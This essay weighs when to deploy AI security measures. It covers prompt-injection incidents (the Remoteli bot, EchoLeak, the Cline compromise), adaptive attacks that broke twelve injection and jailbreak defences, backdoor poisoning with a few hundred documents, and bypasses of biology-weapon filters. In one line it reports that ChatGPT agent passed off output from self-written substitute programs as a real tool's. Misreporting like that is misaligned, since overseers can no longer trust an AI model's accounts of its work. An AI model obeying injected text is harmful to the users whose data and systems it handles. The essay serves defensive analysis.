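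With Gmail's permission, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested an attack on a machine-learning model that Gmail uses. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled the model in 90% of cases, and the altered files still worked. The researchers then sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. To get it through, they also had to make other changes, which might have made a victim less likely to open the file.

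Researchers found that retraining the model or changing its design did little to stop an attacker who could train many similar models to practise on. They instead used a secret key to scramble each file before it reached the model, which they trained on scrambled files. An attacker who practised on 512 similar models and changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed it in Gmail.

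Google deployed the scrambling without waiting for a criminal to use the attack. The defence cost almost nothing to run, so even a very small chance of attack was enough to justify it, and Raff and colleagues' objection to robust models does not apply. The scrambling would not stop someone who stole the private model and its key, but the researchers only wanted to make sure that this model was no longer the weakest part of the system.

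### Prompt injection

In September 2022, prompt injection went from a public demonstration to use in the wild in less than a week. The engineer Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction to ignore his request, and the model followed that instruction. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Four days later, he linked to a news report about pranksters who had used it to take over a Twitter bot belonging to the company Remoteli.io. The AI Incident Database lists the hijacking.

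On the same day, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat many other exploits but not this one. One that he could beat was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent it by sending the commands and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Willison wanted to be confident that he could secure this kind of software before committing to release any.

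The pranks did little harm because the bot could only post messages. AI companies have since built agents that read people's email, run programs and use websites for them. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison's biggest complaint was that the company had said so little about prompt injection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, then discussed it at length in a post that Willison analysed in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Stuckey acknowledged that the problem was unsolved, and recommended that people keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task required access.

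By then there had been more serious demonstrations. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract a company's data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant by sending an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. The following month, Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, telling any AI reviewer to praise them. These researchers were using prompt injection in practice, though they were not criminals.

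An incident in February 2026 did more damage. An intruder published an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline that installed another AI agent on users' computers, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. Cline's developers had been using an AI model to sort problem reports, which anyone could submit, and had allowed the model to run commands. Eight days before the incident, the researcher Adnan Khan had published a way to use such a report to obtain the credentials for releasing new versions. The intruder appears to have used the same method.

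### What restricting agents would have cost

Cline's model only needed to read and label reports, so its developers could have stopped it from running commands with almost no loss of function. They could also have kept it away from anything connected with releases. Neither restriction depends on recognising a malicious report, so both would have worked against wordings nobody had thought of. Willison's warning was already enough to justify both restrictions in 2022.

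A general assistant is harder to restrict. To leak data, an agent must have access to private information, read text from a stranger, and be able to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, but an email assistant that can't read strangers' messages isn't much use.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, suggests how much a subtler restriction reduces what an agent can do. In their design, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, before the system reads anything from outside. A second model reads the outside text but can't take any action, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection.

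Suppose a company's assistant does work worth $1 million a year. If all tasks are equally valuable, losing 7 out of every 84 costs about $83,000 a year. If a leak would cost $5 million and the design would prevent 90% of that loss, the design breaks even when the chance of an attack each year is just under 2%. It would probably have cost more in 2023, when models were worse at planning. The Twitter bot had nothing to leak, so the design would not have been worth any cost there.

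A company therefore needs to redo this calculation whenever it gives an agent new powers, without waiting for news of an attack. The attacks on the Twitter bot and Cline exploited the same weakness, which has been public for more than three years, and the main difference between them was L, the loss.

### Defences that only stop old attacks

Many developers tried to filter out malicious text, often with another AI model, instead of restricting their agents. Willison had already objected to using AI for this in a September 2022 post, *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. By 2025 there was good evidence for his view.

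*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model give an answer it should refuse). Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally used a fixed list of old attacks or a standard automated attack not adapted to the defence.

The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence. A program repeatedly proposed texts, measured how close each came to succeeding, and revised the most promising ones. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defences. The table gives results for the automated attacks.

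| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| RPO | Add a protective instruction tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate model | Above 90% |
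| PIGuard | Filter text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Run the task twice and compare the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also failed. On the scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one person succeeded on every scenario.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can be very misleading. Attacks from a standard list succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, while attacks adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Suppose a company would pay $100,000 a year for such a defence against a $5 million loss, and uses the share of attacks blocked as e in the decision rule. The break-even chance of attack is then about 2% a year based on the fixed test, but 50% based on the adaptive one.

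The true figure for most companies lies somewhere in between. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used a lot of computing power, and in some tests they could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They still consider filters useful against careless attackers, but wouldn't rely on them alone to protect something valuable.

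Researchers had already seen this happen with adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. These defences made the gradient hard to calculate but left the weakness in place, so new attacks still worked. Dullien's trial by a skilled attacker would probably have exposed most of these failures before release. Such trials matter just as much for AI companies' safeguards against weapons misuse, because those have to withstand jailbreaks.

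These results weaken one argument for waiting, that a demonstration shows defenders what to build. A demonstration does show them the weakness, but a defence built around the first few demonstrations may stop only those attacks, and developers who test it against a fixed set of attacks will then wrongly conclude that it works.

### Data poisoning

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents that teach a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase. Ordinary tests would miss this backdoor because the model behaves normally without the phrase.

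Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below. Under that assumption, the attack would become harder as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to each training set, which were meant to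 make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

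This is still a laboratory result. Making a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. An attacker would also have to get the 250 documents past whatever filters the company uses.

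The known real cases are much cruder than the laboratory attacks. In 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, because it learned from its conversations without anyone reviewing them. In 2011 Google planted search results and used them as evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying from it, a sort of poisoning by the defender. Raff and colleagues looked for malicious cases in which the attacker had only limited knowledge of the model, and found none.

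They rated poisoning "Unrealistic" for the average company, partly because an attacker who had to change a lot of data could make better use of his time elsewhere. The finding about 250 documents undermines that reason, at least for simple backdoors. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring either, because nobody would notice a backdoor until someone used the trigger, and it might go unnoticed even then.

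Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a digital signature to each training example and its label, so that nobody can later alter them undetected. This requires few resources, but it would not stop the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, because the documents are already harmful when the company collects them. The company would instead need to filter its data or search the finished model for backdoors.

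An attacker using prompt injection can study the defence before choosing his words, but a poisoner has to commit himself before training begins. This gives the defender one advantage, because the company can later inspect the data and the model with methods that did not exist when the poisoner planted the documents. It can do so only if it has kept the data and a record of where each document came from. Keeping these costs much less than retraining a large model, and a company that waits for the first known attack may be unable to reconstruct them.

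### Why one attack spread and the others did not

Waiting worked well for most companies that declined to buy robust models. They avoided years of the extra mistakes and training costs that come with those models, while phishers kept using simple methods such as blurring logos. Companies that gave agents broad powers before anyone knew how to secure them took a bigger risk.

The difference comes largely from how much effort each attack requires. Computing a gradient requires technical skill and either the model or a good imitation of it, whereas anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a prompt injection or copy one that worked. A defender in 2022 could have seen this difference in effort without knowing how many attacks would follow.

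The effort an attack requires can fall, though. Google made an adversarial example against Gmail far easier to produce when it published its file-type model, and poisoning a large model looked much more practical after Souly and colleagues counted the documents needed. A company that decides to wait should therefore write down what makes the attack hard today, and reconsider when that changes. For a backdoor, such a change may be the clearest signal to act that the company ever gets.

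## Safeguards AI companies adopted before danger was confirmed

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to keep their chat models from helping amateurs make biological weapons, while they were still unsure whether the models could give that help. Both were following policies they had written before they had models that might pose this danger. Researchers can demonstrate a prompt injection or a poisoned model without hurting anyone, but they cannot safely demonstrate this danger in full, because doing so would produce the weapon.

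### If-then policies

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments that required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) later called the policy an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Under such a policy, a company writes down what evidence will make it spend more on safeguards, and does so before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

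Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline and included training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added protection against persistent misuse and against theft of the model weights by skilled criminals. The company left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such capable models would need.

A model required ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures this directly. A company can ask the model difficult virology questions or let experts probe it, but then has to guess how much the answers would help an amateur. A model that fails easy questions is clearly below the threshold, but one that passes them could be above or below it.

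Anthropic explained in May 2025 that the policy required the higher standard for a model that had reached the threshold, or that the company had not yet determined was sufficiently far below it. This rule makes sense when leaving out a needed safeguard would do much more harm than adding an unneeded one. Suppose an unneeded safeguard would waste $50 million, and leaving out a needed one would add $10 billion to the expected damage. The company should then add the safeguard if it sees more than a 0.5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Exam questions and expert opinions can rarely justify 99.5% confidence that a model anywhere near the threshold has not crossed it.

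### Claude Opus 4

In February 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not it had found that the model needed those protections. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice at running them.

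Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025. It did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers said it was fundamentally different from any model they had tried. Anthropic ran a small trial of how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants using Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, compared with 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

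Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 for Opus 4 and was still investigating. It did not say that the model had crossed the threshold, and the evidence did not prove that it had. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous answers. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that divided requests into those that were forbidden, those that were clearly harmless, and those that might be legitimate but were relevant to weapons. Anthropic then had a model generate examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

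Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards reliably on almost any question, rather than trying to stop every leak. Experts had told it that making such a weapon takes a long series of steps that often fail, so an attacker would need a model's help again and again. A jailbreak that yields a single fact, or makes the model much less competent, is of little use to the attacker.

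This aim was precise enough to test, as Dullien's rules for mitigations recommend. Before the release, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding universal jailbreaks in classifiers guarding 3.7 Sonnet. They and other testers found a few that might have worked, which the company fixed. Anthropic also planned to respond to new jailbreaks within days or weeks by generating variations of each one and retraining the classifiers on them.

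ASL-3 also included more than 100 new measures to protect the model weights. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The most unusual measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the weights are so large. If they fill 2 terabytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in under half an hour, but at 1 megabyte a second he would need 23 days, which gives the company far more time to notice. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and had not yet made them strict enough to guarantee such a delay.

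The case for such a limit is much less speculative than the case for the classifiers, because the limit works no matter how the thief got in, and stolen weights would hurt the company even if the model contained no information about biology. However, ASL-3 does not cover theft by governments that target Anthropic specifically. Eight days before the release, the company also excluded sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only those working for a state.

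Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the decision could have been reversed if someone had produced evidence for that conclusion.

### OpenAI's "High" ratings

Two months later OpenAI faced the same problem with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run programs for its user. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards for any model with "High" biological capability, that is, any model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence the agent could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements can together push a model over it even if each one looks minor.

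The test results were mixed. On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, the agent scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of PhD experts, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus. It found errors in laboratory protocols more often than earlier models but less often than the median expert, who scored 42%. It did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

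OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. But they found mistakes that could make a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars, and they thought a beginner would still need practical skill and judgement.

Some results were hard to interpret. The agent apparently changed during SecureBio's testing and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long searches. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. In another test, it could not install a biological design program, so it wrote its own substitutes and passed off their output as the program's.

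OpenAI treats its test scores as a lower limit on what a model can do, because a user with better methods may get more out of it. That is reasonable, but it means a low score can rarely rule out a danger.

In August 2025 OpenAI also rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 High as a precaution, again without definitive evidence. The company had already given its less capable agent that rating on the same basis, so a lower one would have been hard to justify. As a safeguard, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer.

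### What the filters cost

Anthropic measured the drawbacks of its classifiers before deploying them. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that an experimental version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computing and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, the company published a design that needs less computing, in which a simple check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower classifier.

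The table compares the two. The last row assumes a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, and filters that would prevent half of it.

| | January 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Yearly cost of the computing | $237 million | $10 million |
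| Break-even yearly chance of attack | About 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 50,000 |

Few people could confidently say the chance is below 1 in 50,000. On computing costs alone, a precautionary filter is now easy to justify for a danger this large, although the first version was already defensible. Anthropic could only learn how to make the filters cheaper by building them, and the decision rule leaves out this advantage of starting early. The filters' benefit is less certain than their cost because the company measured it on artificial attacks. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met a goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. This system should make more realistic tests of the filters easier to repeat.

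An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose 1% of requests are about biology and all the mistaken refusals are among them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean the model wrongly refuses one biology request in 20. A biologist could find the model unreliable while most other users never noticed the filter.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, had a much broader filter. At launch, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained of harmless requests setting off the filter and sessions stopping mid-task.

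Anthropic knew this would frustrate people. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while Anthropic refined the filter. People who wanted help with programming were better off with the early release, and biologists still got answers from Opus 5. The harm to medical research could be much larger than the cost of computing, but nobody has quantified it.

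### Trials in the laboratory

The companies were most uncertain about whether a model's answers would help anyone do practical laboratory work. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic ran a laboratory study, but with only eight participants it was too small to show much either way. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, though all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

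*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked for 39 sessions of four hours each. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

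The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a fluorescent protein. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

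This is only weak evidence that the models were no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the test has a 5% false positive rate, someone who had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or did nothing should lower their belief in the doubling from 50% to about 40% after seeing no significant difference.

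Other results from the same trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. About 69% of the people with AI managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they took about six days less. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect.

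The models were worst at the DNA task, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells, which a chat can only describe. People who used the models more did not do better. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. On average, they predicted 27% success with AI and 12% without. Companies rely on the judgement of people like these when tests are inconclusive, but here they overestimated both the amateurs and the models.

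The models made a much bigger difference on tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty finding sensitive information despite the safeguards.

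The trials support different conclusions about danger. AI makes planning easier, so the classifiers are a sensible response if planning is what stops would-be attackers. If would-be attackers mostly fail at the laboratory work instead, the models of 2025 added little danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the laboratory evidence mixed. Neither trial tested whether a person could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and carry out the whole process in secret, and an attacker might not be a novice.

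The baseline for measuring uplift is also moving. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI developer Reflection ran a small trial comparing novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the result was not statistically significant, and the participants only wrote plans. This kind of comparison shows how much danger one release adds, but if each company adds only a little to what the last one released, every release can pass while the total danger grows. OpenAI's argument about small steps therefore applies to the whole industry as well as to one company's models.

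### What has turned up in real use

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse, including in biology. Mint's *AI for bioweapons* describes one case in which Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread better and evade the immune system. Such work can serve vaccine research, but a military institute was to carry it out. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), is stronger than this evidence supports, since nobody has shown that the scientists wanted a weapon.

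The threat model behind ASL-3 involves an amateur who needs a model to teach him the basics, but the people in this case were apparently trained scientists at an institution. According to the American radio station WDBO, Anthropic told reporters that older models such as Opus 4 were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That does not settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, because the ASL-3 threshold concerned people with basic training.

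The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers had never worked on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company accidentally gave about 50,000 people unfiltered access, and they produced 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Outside firms had hired the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even an amateur attacker.

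Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from the company's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

This is some evidence that few people attempt such attacks, but it cannot show that the attacks are rare enough to ignore. Finding no cases among 50,000 people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 17,000, or about 600 people among 10 million users. The calculation assumes that contractors resemble other users and that the search would have caught every attempt.

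The finding is more relevant to e, the share of the loss that a safeguard prevents. Anthropic had tested whether people could get past the classifiers, but for 11 months anyone hired by certain contractors could avoid them. The company's first formal risk assessment, published in February 2026, did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low, and now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

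### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the company could add safeguards itself and persuade governments and competitors to do the same by showing them the evidence. In February 2026, it replaced the policy that set these thresholds with version 3.0 and admitted that the others had mostly not followed.

Anthropic's explanation was that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They now passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial and found its results ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that better models are out by the time they finish. The trial by Hong and colleagues began with Opus 4, and when its results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was already selling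 Opus 4.6.

Anthropic responded to its own doubt by taking precautions, but it conceded that this doubt made for "a weak external case" for action by the whole industry. One company can decide to guard against a danger it considers 10% likely, while its competitors decline on the same evidence. The expected harm falls mostly on the public, as with companies that underinvest in security because others bear part of the loss. Anthropic's precautions therefore reduced the danger from its own models but did much less to reduce the danger from other companies' models, though it noted that some of those companies had added similar classifiers.

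Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic no longer promises that, whatever other companies do, it will hold back a model until it has made the risk acceptable. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it does not consider binding, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover the danger that models misbehave on their own.

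Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the public may end up no safer. This argument is sound but limited, because every company can make it about the others, and if they all act on it, none will stop.

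In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credited Anthropic with announcing the change to its policy before breaking the old rules. He still considered the change a broken promise that people had relied on, and thought it would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he called the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside the company, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments.

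The research organisation GovAI took a middle view in its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about what it can do than make commitments it won't keep. It also valued the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But it worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company following a strict if-then rule must choose between stopping too often and interpreting the threshold generously. Dropping the rule avoids that choice but also removes the main benefit of writing it in advance, which was to limit what the company could rationalize later.

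Anthropic has revised the policy four more times and has logged the first three changes (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may still pause development whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model used to cross it if it could "significantly help" the people who might make them. Now it has to be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic said the new wording describes the danger better. But its model Claude Mythos 5, which it judged had not crossed the new threshold, would probably have crossed the old one. Anthropic thought that the model without safeguards could significantly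 help well-resourced attackers.

A company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion, even if the new version is better. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 with far stricter biology filters than Opus 4 had, so the threshold was no longer a good guide to which safeguards the company would use.

### Whether anyone has removed a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic said it might withdraw ASL-3 protections if a model turned out not to need them. It has not withdrawn them for that reason, and by July 2026 it was promising in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to "maintain or improve" them.

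Either Herley's ratchet, in which defenders add measures and can never show that one was unnecessary, or a danger that really is growing would lead to this outcome. Anthropic now treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological weapons. If that is right, the safeguards it built for Opus 4 are needed today even if Opus 4 did not need them. Finding out whether Opus 4 needed them would no longer save much money, so nobody has much reason to pay for a trial.

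Anthropic narrowed the filter on Fable 5 in August 2026, the clearest relaxation of a safeguard. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked requests, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the older model. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. The filter still catches questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design, so professional researchers cannot use the model for much of their work. Anthropic is developing a way to give vetted researchers access.

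Anthropic still believed that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift, but it had become better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. A defender can make this improvement without knowing how likely an attack is, and users benefit immediately. When the first failure could be catastrophic, starting with a broad filter and narrowing it is safer than the reverse, provided that the company does narrow it. Anthropic had a reason to hurry because Fable 5's users complained loudly and could move to a competitor. Companies face less pressure to narrow a safeguard that inconveniences only a few specialists.

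### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted another model because of an ability the model had already demonstrated. In April 2026 the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write working exploits. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web.

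With Opus 4, Anthropic had to infer practical ability in biology from exam questions. An exploit can be tested directly by seeing whether it takes over a test machine, and the software's maintainers can check the result themselves. This gave Anthropic the strong case to outsiders that it had lacked in biology, and gave other companies an obvious reason to take part. Anthropic could also wait for a demonstration at little risk, without anyone first suffering an attack, because it ran the tests itself before anyone outside had the model.

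Restricting the model was useful mainly because it gave software makers time to fix flaws. They can often fix a flaw within weeks, and once enough people have installed the fix, information from the model about that flaw is much less useful to an attacker. Delaying a model with dangerous biological abilities would help less, because there is no comparably quick way to protect people from a new pathogen.

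The time was also limited. By October, OpenAI had an unreleased model with similar abilities, as its search of the Linux kernel showed. Meanwhile, Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use its strongest models to restricting what the public could do with them. Fable 5 has filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to an older model, so in Anthropic's tests it was about as good at hacking as that older model.

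Even a short list of approved users was hard to enforce. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological questions. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and then cut off their access within 90 minutes.

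## How much evidence to require when the first loss could be catastrophic

A company can safely test whether a model writes working exploits, but not whether it would help an amateur start an epidemic. If the first proof is an epidemic, it comes too late to be useful. Barth and colleagues' result in favour of reacting to attacks does not cover this case, because it assumes that no single attack is catastrophic. A defender must either act on weaker evidence or accept the danger. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this choice for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, mostly in connection with pollution.

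Their arguments can be tested on two safeguards against the same danger. Suppose someone could use an AI model in an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. A company could install the cheaper filter from the previous section, which costs $10 million a year and would stop half of such attacks. Or a government could ban the release of every new model until its developer proves it safe. Say the ban would stop 90% of attacks and cost society $50 billion a year in lost benefits (an invented figure). Under the decision rule, the filter breaks even if the chance of an attack each year is 1 in 50,000, and the ban breaks even if it is about 1 in 18.

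### Weak and strong precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions of the principle. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, says that people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity, which, read strictly, rules out any action that hasn't been proven safe.

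Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, the company cannot reject the filter just because nobody has yet shown an amateur making a weapon with the model's help. The principle does not require the company to install the filter, however. It gives the ban little support, because the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures and the ban is cost-effective only if an attack is quite likely.

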